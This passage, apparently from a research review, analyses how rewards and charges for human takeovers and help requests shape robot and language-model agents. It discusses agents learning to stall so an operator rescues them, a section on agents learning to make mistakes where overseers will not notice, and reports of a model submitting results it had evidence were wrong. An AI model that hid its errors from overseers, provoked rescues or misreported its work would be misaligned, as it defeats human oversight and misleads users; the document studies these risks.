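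The same paper also shows that the number of takeovers is an unreliable sign that an agent seeks them, because it depends on the person as well as the agent. HACO was trained with an experienced supervisor, who had driven for at least 20 hours in the simulator, and with an amateur, who had driven for less than one. The amateur was in control for 48% of the steps and the experienced driver for 31%. Training with the amateur also led to more collisions (166 versus 37) and a slightly lower success rate in the test (75% versus 82%). HACO penalized takeovers in both cases. To show that an agent seeks takeovers, an experiment would have to compare agents with and without a penalty under the same person, or under people who follow the same rules for stepping in.

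### Long takeovers that end in success

People also take over from real robots during training. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, assembling a shelf and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images. The agent receives a positive reward when a trained classifier judges that the task is complete and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for gripper movements in some tasks. A human operator can take control of the arm at any time with a 3D mouse, and the agent receives no penalty when this happens.

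Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly giving long, infrequent interventions that end in success. They write that such interventions make the learner overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make training unstable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot holds a memory card above its slot and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot tries to insert the card, it needs 30 steps and succeeds 30% of the time. Otherwise the card tilts in the gripper and the attempt fails. Trying is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.99³⁰, or 0.22. If the robot hovers above the slot instead, the operator loses patience after 20 steps, takes over and inserts the card in another 30. The reward arrives after 50 steps with certainty. Once learning has propagated that reward back to the hovering states, hovering is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61, even though a robot that hovers would never insert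 the card without the operator.

The operator has in effect rewarded the robot for stalling. This is a realistic risk because operators do step in when a robot is stuck. Luo and colleagues describe interventions as crucial when the robot reaches a state it can't recover from or settles into a poor habit that would take it a long time to break by itself.

Hovering earns much less credit when the operator makes only a short correction. Suppose the operator just nudges the card into line and hands control back, the whole attempt still takes 50 steps, and the robot now succeeds 40% of the time. Hovering is then worth 0.4 × 0.61, or 0.24, which is barely more than trying. The outcome now depends mostly on the robot's own skill, so the learned value is closer to what the robot could achieve alone. The correction also shows the robot how to line up the card, which should raise the value of trying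 on later attempts.

In HIL-SERL, the credit probably doesn't pass back as completely as in this example. Its backups use the next action that the robot's own policy would choose, and the robot has often not tried that action in the states the operator produced, so the neural network must estimate its value from other data. Early in training there is little data showing that the robot's actions are worse than the operator's, which may be why Luo and colleagues see the problem mainly then.

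HIL-SERL stores its data in a way that gives takeovers extra weight. It keeps human demonstrations in one store and training experience in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. The operator's interventions go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. If the operator controls the arm for 20% of the steps, human actions make up all of the first half of the batch and 20% of the second, or 60% in total. This helps when the operator's actions are good examples, but it also means that a few long successes by the operator can dominate what the network learns about value.

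Long takeovers also hurt HACO. In its third ablation, making takeovers longer and rarer roughly halved the success rate. Li and colleagues say that such takeovers make the penalty sparse. The agent is penalized only at the first step of a takeover, so ten short takeovers give it ten signals about what it did wrong, and one long takeover gives it one. HIL-SERL has no penalty for takeovers, so sparse penalties can't explain its problem. The advice to correct briefly and often therefore has a different reason in each system.

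In HIL-SERL, operators gave short, specific corrections and stepped in less as the robot improved, which limited how much it could gain by stalling. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training on most tasks, and 6 hours on the timing belt, the finished policies succeeded in every evaluation trial, while policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged a 49.7% success rate. So agents don't always learn to rely on takeovers that carry no penalty.

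### Depending on help without seeking it

An agent that never learned to provoke help can still fail without it. Suppose the mug is near the edge again, pulling it inward is worth 0.9, and an automatic filter that blocks unsafe actions replaces every outward push with an inward pull. If the learner credits the outcome to the action the agent chose, it also values the outward push at 0.9. The agent then has no reason to prefer either action and may choose the push half the time. Once the filter is removed, those pushes send the mug to the floor.

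If the learner records the action that the arm carried out, it never updates its value estimate for the outward push. If that estimate starts at 0, the agent correctly pulls the mug inward. If it starts at 1, the agent chooses the push every time, and the filter always blocks it.

The block doesn't increase the agent's return in either case, so the agent is not seeking it. The agent only depends on the filter to prevent a mistake it has never experienced. When the two actions are tied at 0.9, even a tiny penalty for being blocked makes the agent prefer the inward pull. But an agent that gains from a rescue keeps provoking it until the penalty is larger than the gain.

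This is also why the HACO ablation can't separate the two explanations. HACO's penalty for takeovers discourages the agent from provoking them, and it is also one of the few signals from which the agent can learn that the road's edge is bad. Without the penalty, an agent could drive off the road in a test either because it seeks takeovers or because it never learned that the edge is bad.

Imitation learning gives cleaner evidence of dependence, because an agent that only copies a person's actions doesn't estimate returns and so has no incentive to provoke a takeover. Li and colleagues tested two such methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, with one run each. Both started from 30,000 recorded steps of human driving. Each agent then drove for four rounds of 5,000 steps, during which a person could take over, and learned from the person's corrections after each round.

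| Method | Collisions during all of training | Collisions per test episode, alone | Reached destination, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 38.35 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 77.38 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30.14 | 0.79 | 83% |

During training, HG-DAgger looked almost as safe as HACO. Driving without a person, it had three times as many collisions per episode and hardly ever reached its destination. Much of this is poor learning, since HG-DAgger, unlike IWR, gives no extra weight to the few moments when the person corrected it. But the low number of collisions in training was mostly due to the person, so an experimenter who saw only that number would have wrongly thought that the agent could drive.

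The theory behind these systems has the same limitation. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the failure rate during training, which depends on how often the person acts unsafely, how often the person fails to step in and how much freedom they allow the agent. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's own skill, so it applies only to the person and agent together. The proof also assumes that the agent's probability density over actions never exceeds 1, which may not hold once the agent concentrates on a narrow range of actions.

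*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* contains a result that does compare the agent with the pair. It limits the difference between the states that the car visits in training and the states that the agent would visit alone:

difference in states ≤ β × γ/(1 − γ) × average disagreement between person and agent.

Both the difference and the disagreement range from 0, for identical behaviour, to 2, for no overlap. β is the share of the disagreement that falls in moments when the person has control. HACO uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes γ/(1 − γ) equal to 99. Since the difference cannot exceed 2, the inequality is informative only when β times the disagreement is below about 0.02. If β were 0.27, the disagreement would have to be below 0.075. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the agent already behaves almost exactly like the person, or when the person has almost stopped stepping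 in.

Even a successful agent can pick up habits from the people who intervene in its training. Li and colleagues found that HACO's agents drove more cautiously than agents trained by ordinary trial and error, and often gave way at intersections. They attribute this to how people usually rescue a car, by slowing it down.

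## When does a charge for help stop an agent from asking in a real trap?

If asking is free, a trapped agent loses nothing by asking. A charge for help can stop it from asking in four ways. The charge may be higher than a rescue is worth. The agent may underestimate the value of a rescue and never ask, so it never gets the experience that would correct its estimate. The charge may fall on an action that did not cause the trouble. Or the agent may learn to avoid being noticed rather than to avoid the hazard. All four follow from how agents learn values, but there is little direct evidence for them. None of the studies in this section measures how often a trapped agent fails to ask, and in the one study where agents are charged for requesting their own resets, the problem was mostly too many requests.

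### Charges above the value of a rescue

In the four-state example, the agent in the barren trap stops asking at a charge of 18, which is the discounted value of the region where the rescue leaves it. This assumes that the person always comes. Suppose instead that each request brings help with probability ρ and that the agent pays for every request, answered or not. If it keeps asking until somebody comes, the value w of this plan satisfies

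w = −c + γ[ρV(r) + (1 − ρ)w].

Asking is better than staying in the trap, which is worth 0, only when ργV(r) is greater than c. The highest charge at which the agent still asks falls from 18 to 9 if the operator answers half of the requests, and to 1.8 if the operator answers one in ten. An agent that asks an attentive operator for help may therefore stop asking at the same charge when the operator gets busy. Charging for each rescue instead of each request keeps the limit at 18, because the charge then applies only when help arrives.

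V(r) also leaves out part of a rescue's benefit. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to stand up from the ground without any resets. With DDPG, one of the four algorithms they tried, the robot's height and posture stayed in a small, low-reward range for a long time, although it could have moved out of that range. They then added free resets at random moments, at three rates. The best rate increased the trained policy's advantage over random behaviour by 35% for DDPG and 201% for soft actor-critic. The resets helped because they moved the robot out of positions that it explored too weakly to leave. An agent that compares the charge with V(r) doesn't count this benefit, so it will ask for help less often than is best for its training.

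### Estimates that the agent never corrects

Early in training, an agent can fail to ask for help because it underestimates what help is worth. Suppose a rescue leads to the better region, which is worth 20, but the agent still estimates its value at 5. With a charge of 10, the agent values asking at 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 and staying in the barren trap at 0, so it doesn't ask. Asking is really worth 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, but the agent can only learn this from a rescue, so its estimate stays low as long as it doesn't ask.

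The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that values the region at 35 will ask, incur the charge of 10, earn less than it expected and lower its estimate.

Random exploration can get the agent to start asking. Suppose that the agent asks by chance once in every 100 steps it spends in a trap, and that each rescue moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 20. After five rescues the estimate is 11.1, just high enough to make asking worth the charge. Those rescues take about 500 steps in traps and incur 50 in charges. Many training schedules reduce exploration over time, so an agent that first gets trapped late in training may never reach five rescues. If the charge started at 4, the agent with the estimate of 5 would ask straight away, and once it had learned the true value, it would keep asking at any charge below 18.

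The problem is less serious when a rescue returns the agent to states that it also reaches by itself, because it can then learn their value through ordinary practice. But a trapped agent gets no such practice, so if it falls in early, its estimates for everything outside the trap can improve only through further learning from the data it already has.

The closest formal treatment, *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), concerns penalties for getting information. It describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it observes that reward only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to learn this.

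The usual remedy for too little exploration is optimism: the agent starts with high estimates for everything untried and tries each option until the observed rewards lower its estimate. This fails in the corridor. Both coins start with the same high estimate, so the agent takes the left one, which is nearer. It doesn't observe a reward, so its estimate stays the same and it keeps taking that coin. Pushing the button appears to bring only a loss, so the agent never pushes it. Parisi and colleagues get around this by occasionally sending the agent to the combination of state and action it has tried least, however low its estimated value.

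After a rescue, the agent does observe the rewards it earns, so optimism can work if it extends to the place where the rescue leads. An agent that starts with an estimate of 30 for the better region will ask at a charge of 10 and learn the region's true value. The corridor is a better model of help that consists of information, such as a person telling a robot whether it has done a job properly. Asmar and Kochenderfer's rover agents, which were unsure of their adviser and never asked at a penalty of 1, are a similar case. Unreliable answers make the problem worse. In the simulations of *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a charged request reveals the reward only some of the time, and the less often it does, the more attempts the agent needs to find a good policy.

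### Agents that control their own resets

Wan and colleagues also tested agents that could request a reset at any moment. They used five simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as possible: a cheetah, a four-legged ant, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. They removed the automatic resets for robots that fall or flip over, and added to each action a number between 0 and 1 that set the probability of a reset at that step. The tasks were otherwise the same, which implies the same penalty of 10 per reset.

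Each algorithm trained for ten runs of 3 million steps. The table shows how often the finished policies reset in 10,000 steps, for three of the four algorithms. The first number in each cell is for agents that controlled their own resets, and the second is for agents with automatic resets.

| Robot | DDPG | Soft actor-critic | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 103.5; 1.8 | 228.5; 0.1 | 14.0; 2.9 |
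| Ant | 129.8; 21.3 | 86.2; 2.6 | 66.6; 7.9 |
| Hopper | 104.1; 54.3 | 129.2; 52.3 | 58.5; 64.7 |
| Humanoid | 3,119.7; 330.9 | 313.5; 163.5 | 215.2; 171.5 |
| Walker | 1,125.1; 71.4 | 698.1; 91.1 | 52.6; 74.0 |

In 13 of these 15 comparisons, agents reset more often when they controlled their own resets. The humanoid trained with DDPG reset about once every three steps. Its reset penalties came to 3.1 per step, and its reward of 4.10 per step was below the roughly 4.6 that random behaviour earns with automatic resets. All four algorithms did considerably worse on the humanoid when they had to learn when to reset, which the researchers attribute to its much larger number of possible states. On the other robots, the rewards were often similar. PPO did better on the cheetah and the ant when it controlled its resets, and also learned more steadily.

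Some of the averages depend on very few runs. Soft actor-critic averaged 228.5 resets for the cheetah, with a standard error of 220, as would happen if one of the ten runs reset about 2,200 times and the other nine hardly at all.

Exploration probably accounts for part of the excess. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the other experiments. If a policy sets the reset probability to 0 and this noise can only raise it, the average probability is about 0.04, or one reset every 25 steps. The researchers therefore tried much smaller noise for this one number, down to 0.00005. They also had to change soft actor-critic, because its usual exploration setting led to very frequent resets even at the end of training. Before learning started, they collected data with a low reset probability, because a purely random policy would have reset every second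 step.

So, on average, the agents didn't fall into the self-sustaining silence described above. Noise kept making them ask, and the setup allowed them to ask at every step. But the study can't rule out silence in particular traps, because it counted resets and not how long a robot lay on the ground. PPO's hopper and walker reset a little less often than with automatic resets, which could mean that they fell less often or that they sometimes stayed down. Wan and colleagues also didn't measure the charge at which agents would stop resetting themselves, because they compared penalties of 1 and 100 only for automatic resets.

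### Learning from interventions alone

People who supervise robots often step in without being asked, and an agent can learn from the fact that they did. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses these interventions as the only source of reward. The step just before a person intervenes gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The person may then control the robot for a few steps before handing it back. The agent learns off-policy from both its own data and the person's.

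The argument for this design is that people can spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late, but penalizing the car for needing the driver can teach it to avoid such situations.

This only works if interventions follow bad actions. In RLIF's model of the operator, the probability of an intervention in state s is

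β if Q(s, operator's action) > Q(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Here Q is the operator's own judgement of how good each action is, which may be much better than their skill at the task. δ is the margin of error they tolerate, and β was typically 0.95 in the experiments. Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the shortfall in the operator's skill or judgement, whichever is smaller, plus a term that grows with δ.

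The simulated results are strong when the model holds. The researchers trained agents to turn a pen in a robot hand and to move a walker and a hopper, with simulated operators of different skill. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. With an operator at about 20% of that level, RLIF's walker scored 102.9, compared with 11.9 for the imitation method HG-DAgger. With an operator at about 15%, its hopper scored 108.0, compared with 25.2. Each agent began with 10 to 50 recorded runs from expert datasets, but copying recorded behaviour alone scored only 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper.

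Performance falls when operators intervene at the wrong moments. The walker with the weakest operator scored 19.1 when interventions were random, instead of 102.9. Training Q on worse data, which changed the same operator's judgement but not its skill, lowered the score to 66.8 with mediocre judgement and 33.6 with poor judgement. But with an operator at 110% of the reference level, random interventions still gave a score of 106.5, probably because the operator's own actions were such good data.

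On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the robot had little time to get into a trap and stay there.

RLIF models human error with a single number, β, so an operator who misses 30% of bad actions also interrupts 30% of good ones. The model has no separate setting for an inattentive person, who is more likely to miss most mistakes and interrupt almost nothing. Suppose such a person catches one bad action in ten and never interrupts a good one. The average penalty is then 0.1 for a bad action and 0 for a good one. This still favors good actions, but the agent has to make many more mistakes to learn the difference.

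### Late interventions

Unlike RLIF's simulated operators, real ones often don't react immediately. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses data from real interventions and finds that the robot's action was about as good, relative to the best available action, when people stepped in as when they did not. Before the takeovers, though, the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had got worse for a period. People seem to react to a lack of progress over several steps rather than to one bad action. A penalty on the last step before the intervention then falls on an action that is no worse than those around it.

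Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw several kinds of delay when people supervised their simulated agents. Some people didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. In their example, a robot drifts off its path toward a tree. If the person takes over just before it would crash, a robot that imitates the person learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues report that late interventions make imitation learning less effective overall. To correct for this, they ask the person afterwards roughly how late they were and use the answers to estimate which earlier steps were bad.

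An agent that learns values can handle a late penalty better, because backups carry the penalty back to earlier steps. If a robot acts ten times per second and the operator is two seconds late, a discount factor of 0.99 still passes 82% of the penalty back to the original mistake. But the penalty can also fall on a correction that the robot has just begun. Li and colleagues use this to explain why the HACO car never left its starting point.

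RLIF's agent cannot request help. If it could, the request would often be the step just before an intervention, so RLIF's rule would penalize the agent directly for asking and only through backups for the mistake. None of these studies has combined RLIF's rule with an agent that can ask for help.

Newer systems soften the penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads it over several steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the last step, and applies it only to the first few takeovers in each attempt so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for success. *GAINS* (2026) keeps a penalty of 1 on the last step but gives a reward of 10 for completing the task. It treats human signals as inconsistent, because of fatigue and the speed at which robots act, and learns the spread of possible returns so that inconsistent interventions do less damage.

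In the real-robot experiments of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the timing of interventions significantly affected how well training converged, including for HIL-SERL. The researchers wrote a procedure to make operators more consistent. Operators complete the task themselves in the first three to five attempts. From then on, they let the robot explore after a severe deviation and step in early only if such deviations keep happening. After five failed attempts in a row, they demonstrate the whole task again. The researchers concede that operators can't follow the procedure strictly.

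### Avoiding notice

When an agent is penalized each time a person steps in, its expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the probability that the person notices and acts. The agent can lower it by making fewer mistakes or by making them where nobody notices. Suppose an operator intervenes nine times in ten when a robot arm slides a mug toward the edge of a table in plain view, but only one time in ten when the arm does so behind a shelf. If the penalty is 1, moving behind the shelf lowers the expected penalty from 0.9 to 0.1 without making the mug any safer.

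With RLIF's reward, an agent can do no better than to be stuck in a trap that nobody notices, because it then gets 0 per step, the highest possible reward. A robot that works well still gets interrupted by mistake one step in twenty when β is 0.95, which makes its value about −5 with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward for finishing the task makes hiding less attractive. With GAINS's rewards and the same discount factor, a success 50 steps away is worth 6.05, so an agent would accept up to six interventions on the way instead of hiding. It would still hide if it thought that success was unlikely, which is often the case for an agent in a trap.

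Asking for help draws the operator's attention, whereas hiding avoids it. If the agent is penalized only when it asks, it receives no extra penalty for a fall it never reports. If it is penalized for the fall whether or not it asks, for example because a sensor detects the fall, asking adds no further penalty. None of the studies here reports whether agents spent more time in places where operators were slow to notice them, so any such tendency is only a prediction from the reward.

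### Robots that learn when to send an alert

A charge for requests may also have no effect on when an agent asks. In SPARQ, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H's system, a fixed rule decides when to ask, so the robot doesn't learn this from the reward. The charge of 0.05 per request was also too small to matter. After subtracting it, a version that asked at every step scored 198.4, slightly more than SPARQ's 192.4, while a version without help scored 91.1 and picked up the cube only 61% of the time. Under SPARQ's rule, an agent in a trap would ask until its budget ran out and then stop asking permanently. However, the task has no traps, and the study doesn't count missed requests.

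In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, an exploring robot learns when to alert an operator, who can help by marking a point on the map for it to go to. The researchers trained its policy on 134 recorded missions in simulation. If an alert leads to help and then to progress, the robot gets a reward of 6 to 11, depending on how much new area it explores. If the help brings no progress, it loses 1. If nobody helps, it gains 1 if it was really stuck and loses 1 if it gets going again by itself. A stuck robot therefore does better by asking, unless it expects the help to fail.

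The trained policy sends most of its alerts when it predicts that it will make little progress alone, and among those moments it sends more when it predicts that help will work. A robot that predicts little benefit from its operator's help therefore sends fewer alerts when it is in difficulty. This saves the operator's time if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the robot doesn't alert a person who could have freed it. Nothing in this study would have corrected that error, because the policy didn't change after training.

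Twenty people, most of them new to the task, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third it used the learned policy to decide when to send alerts.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
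|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot sent about six fewer alerts per session and explored more. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8.0 useful alerts per session with the fixed rules and 6.7 with the learned policy, so perhaps one of the six avoided alerts would have been useful. The robot may have missed a moment when it needed help, or it may have got into difficulty less often, and we can't tell which from the published figures. The operators could also step in without an alert, so failing to ask didn't necessarily leave the robot stuck.

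In simulation, the researchers picked 40 moments at random and replayed each one with and without a person's help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. The same method could show how often the robot should have asked for help but didn't, but the researchers did not replay the moments when it was stuck and did not ask.

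## What do language-model agents learn when questions to a person are rewarded or charged for?

A language model that writes code or queries a database rarely gets trapped the way a robot does, but it can still need a person, usually because it lacks information. If a user wants the number of "quick" pit stops in a set of races and nobody has said how many seconds count as quick, searching the database won't help, and the agent has to ask or guess. Developers let it ask by giving it a tool, a command it can write into its output to send a person a question and get the answer back as text. Using the tool is a request for help, like a robot's call for a reset.

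### Learning to ask from task success

Language models commonly learn by attempting the same task several times. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the words of an attempt more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses this method and applies the adjustment to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its reasoning. A question therefore shares the score of the whole attempt, unlike RESET in a reset-equipped MDP, which has its own value.

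Suppose a correct result scores 1 and any other result scores 0, and an instruction has two equally plausible readings. In nine attempts, the model asks once and succeeds. It guesses the other eight times and is right four times. The average score is 0.56. The attempt with the question scores 0.44 above that average, but so does each correct guess. Training still moves the model toward asking, because the eight guesses average 0.5, which is 0.06 below the overall average. But this push is weak and indirect, since the model gets the same reward for a correct result whether it asked or guessed.

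Training often neither encourages nor discourages questions. If the instructions are complete, attempts with and without a question do equally well. If none of the nine attempts contains a question, there is no question for training to reinforce. Tasks with several gaps are also hard to learn from. A model that asks about each of four gaps with probability 1/4 fills all four only once in 256 attempts on average, so if success requires all four answers, the score is almost always 0. When questions help and carry no penalty, however, the model has no reason to stop asking.

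Some researchers therefore reward questions separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify* (2026) keeps the reward for the final answer and adds credit for each question. A second model with fixed parameters estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the user's reply, and the credit is the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If a reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the credit is log 4, or about 1.4, and if the reply changes nothing, the credit is 0. This method also gives no signal when an attempt contains no question. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses another language model to judge the quality of the questions, and reports a success rate after training that is 80% higher than the untrained model's.

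A user's limited patience can also act as a charge on questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the model must ask a fixed number of questions, so it learns only what to ask. One version trains with a simulated user who answers every question, and another with a user who has an unknown time limit. The researchers expected the impatient user to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. Suppose one answer is worth 0.6, another is worth 0.3, and the user has a 50% chance of leaving after the first answer. Asking the better question first is then worth 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 on average, and asking it second is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With the patient user, both orders are worth 0.9.

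### Tasks with hidden gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents ask when they should. The researchers took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing tests and put three to five gaps, which they call blockers, into each. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a pair of contradictory instructions. They kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model could pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

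The agent has a tool for asking a person, but another language model answers the questions. This model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question is aimed at one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It also rejects questions that are too broad.

Agents discover most blockers only after they start working, so an agent that asks all its questions at the beginning will miss most of what it needs. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

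The table shows the share of tasks that four models passed within three attempts, the share of blockers they asked about, and the share of their questions aimed at a blocker.

| Model | Passed with all answers given | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
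| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

Pass rates are low partly because an agent needs every answer to pass a task. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about a quarter of the blockers and passed almost no tasks. In a longer list of results, GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, asked about 55% of the blockers in the programming tasks and passed 32% of those tasks. The figures don't show how often an agent should ask in ordinary work, because the researchers built every task so that an agent fails if it doesn't ask.

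Some agents failed to ask even when they had evidence of trouble. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by type. In 20 of its failures on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or submitted work it had reason to distrust. In 8 of these, it had explicit evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked. In some cases it had written that the task was impossible. The GPT models more often started from a wrong belief and never noticed that anything was missing. The test doesn't charge for questions, so a charge can't explain either pattern.

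The researchers attribute these habits to training, which they think rewards finished tasks and pleasing answers but does not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. This is plausible, but they present no evidence about how the companies trained these models.

### Rewarding relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model gets +0.3 for a question aimed at a blocker and −0.1 for one that is irrelevant or already answered. At the end, it also gets a reward equal to the share of the task's blockers it asked about. In a task with four blockers, asking about each one therefore earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and asking about all four with no wasted questions earns 2.2.

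The researchers describe a gate that is meant to stop the model from never asking: the final reward is 0 unless the model has found at least one blocker. As written, the gate changes nothing, because a model that has found no blockers has a share of 0 anyway. What works against silence is the reward for good questions. If a question has a probability q of hitting a new blocker, it is worth

0.55q − 0.1(1 − q),

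which is positive when q is above about 15%. A model whose questions succeed less often than that does better by staying silent, since silence brings exactly 0. The reward therefore favours asking only if the model already asks fairly good questions or finds some by chance.

A threshold of 15% is also low enough to encourage too many questions. Trinh and colleagues score agents by Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of blockers found, which is low if either share is low. Suppose one agent finds all four blockers and asks ten irrelevant questions, while another finds two and asks nothing irrelevant. The first gets a higher reward (2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, against 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1) but a lower Ask-F1 (0.44, against 0.67). If each relevant question finds a different blocker, one more question raises the expected Ask-F1 only when its chance of finding a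 blocker is more than half the current score. An agent with a score of 0.6 should therefore ask only when that chance is above 30%, twice the threshold set by the reward.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the model solves the task. A model that asks about every blocker and then submits an empty file gets the same 2.2 as one that uses the answers. But it can't earn more by creating new problems, because the researchers fixed the list of blockers in advance and repeated questions lose reward. The robot arm that knocks its mug off the table has no such limit, since it can keep creating new needs for help.

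The researchers trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. On new tasks of the kind it had trained on, each copy found more blockers, asked a larger share of relevant questions, and passed more tasks than before training. Each copy's questions also improved on the other kind of task, but by less. With 30 tasks in a test set, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

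Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself. The transfer between domains supports this, but the model could also have learned the simpler habit of asking several narrow questions in any task. That habit would improve results in both domains too, because every training and test task had at least three blockers and the answering model accepts only specific questions. Tasks with nothing missing would separate the two explanations, because a model that detects gaps should ask nothing there. The researchers also report no comparison model trained on task success alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding the questions.

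The answering model also makes mistakes. In a check against human judgements, it recognised 91% of valid questions, which suggests that about one valid question in eleven is penalised as irrelevant.

### A household robot that can ask what a person wants

Under the reward in *PACT*, asking a question has a higher expected reward than carrying on when the probability that the question is needed exceeds (1 + c)/3, where c is the charge for asking. At a charge of 0.2, this threshold is 40%. Removing the charge lowers it only to 33%, because a robot that asks still gives up the chance to earn a reward of 1 for correctly carrying on. A charge of 1, as large as the penalty for missing a needed question, raises the threshold only to 67%.

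One alternative in *PACT* does not reward the robot for working independently. The robot loses c when it asks and e when it makes a mistake that asking would have prevented. Asking is then the better choice when the probability p of such a mistake is greater than c/e. With c = 0.2 and e = 1, the threshold is 20%. With no penalty for asking, the robot would always ask. So two designs with the same penalties for asking and for mistakes can lead to quite different amounts of asking.

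The researchers tested the designs in five virtual homes with ten simulated people, whose habits and personality traits shaped what they did each hour. A language model interpreted what the robot saw. The robot watched a person begin an activity, such as fetching the first of several objects, and had to work out how to help with the rest. It could ask what the person intended and then which task needed doing. A run lasted five days with one person or nine days with three people in rotation. Training updated the robot's rule for asking at the end of each day.

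The robot trained by reinforcement learning helped accurately and asked less often than several of its competitors, as did the robot without the reward for independence. A robot that only followed a prompt with two worked examples was also accurate but asked the most. Other prompted robots, which reasoned at length about their own uncertainty, seldom asked and sometimes acted on a wrong guess.

Both trained robots often asked many questions at first and fewer later. *PACT* attributes this to the robot's accumulated history, which makes later questions unnecessary. But the robot was also learning from a penalty on each question during those days, which would make it ask less even if it needed answers just as often. The trained robots' comparatively stable performance fits *PACT*'s explanation. A direct test would need to count the needed questions that the robot skipped each day.

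To weigh accuracy against the number of questions, the researchers divide accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks once every two steps scores 0.8/1.5 = 0.53, the same as a robot that never asks and is right 53% of the time. A person might well prefer the robot that asks, since the other puts the wrong things away about half the time.

In these experiments, a judge knew what the simulated person really wanted and used that knowledge to decide whether each question was necessary. In a real home, the robot would have to get that information from the person, which is itself a kind of intervention.

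### Searching before asking

A charge can also make an agent search more before it asks. In a numerical example from Wang and colleagues, an agent facing a charge of 60 searches up to six times before asking, although the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second, 14% on the third and 2.2% on the sixth.

At a charge of 60, the sixth search is still worth making. If it succeeds, the agent avoids the charge, a further cost of 1 for the person's answer and an expected wait that costs 2, or 63 in total. The chance of success is 2.2%, so the expected saving is 1.4. This exceeds the search's total cost of 1.1, which is 0.1 for the search itself and 1 for delaying the question by one period. The seventh search would succeed with probability 1.1%, so its expected saving is only 0.7, and the agent asks instead.

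Once the agent has asked, it can't get the charge back, so the charge no longer affects what it does. It may still search while it waits, because finding the answer saves the person the work of replying and ends the wait early. In the example, searching is worthwhile until five searches have failed.

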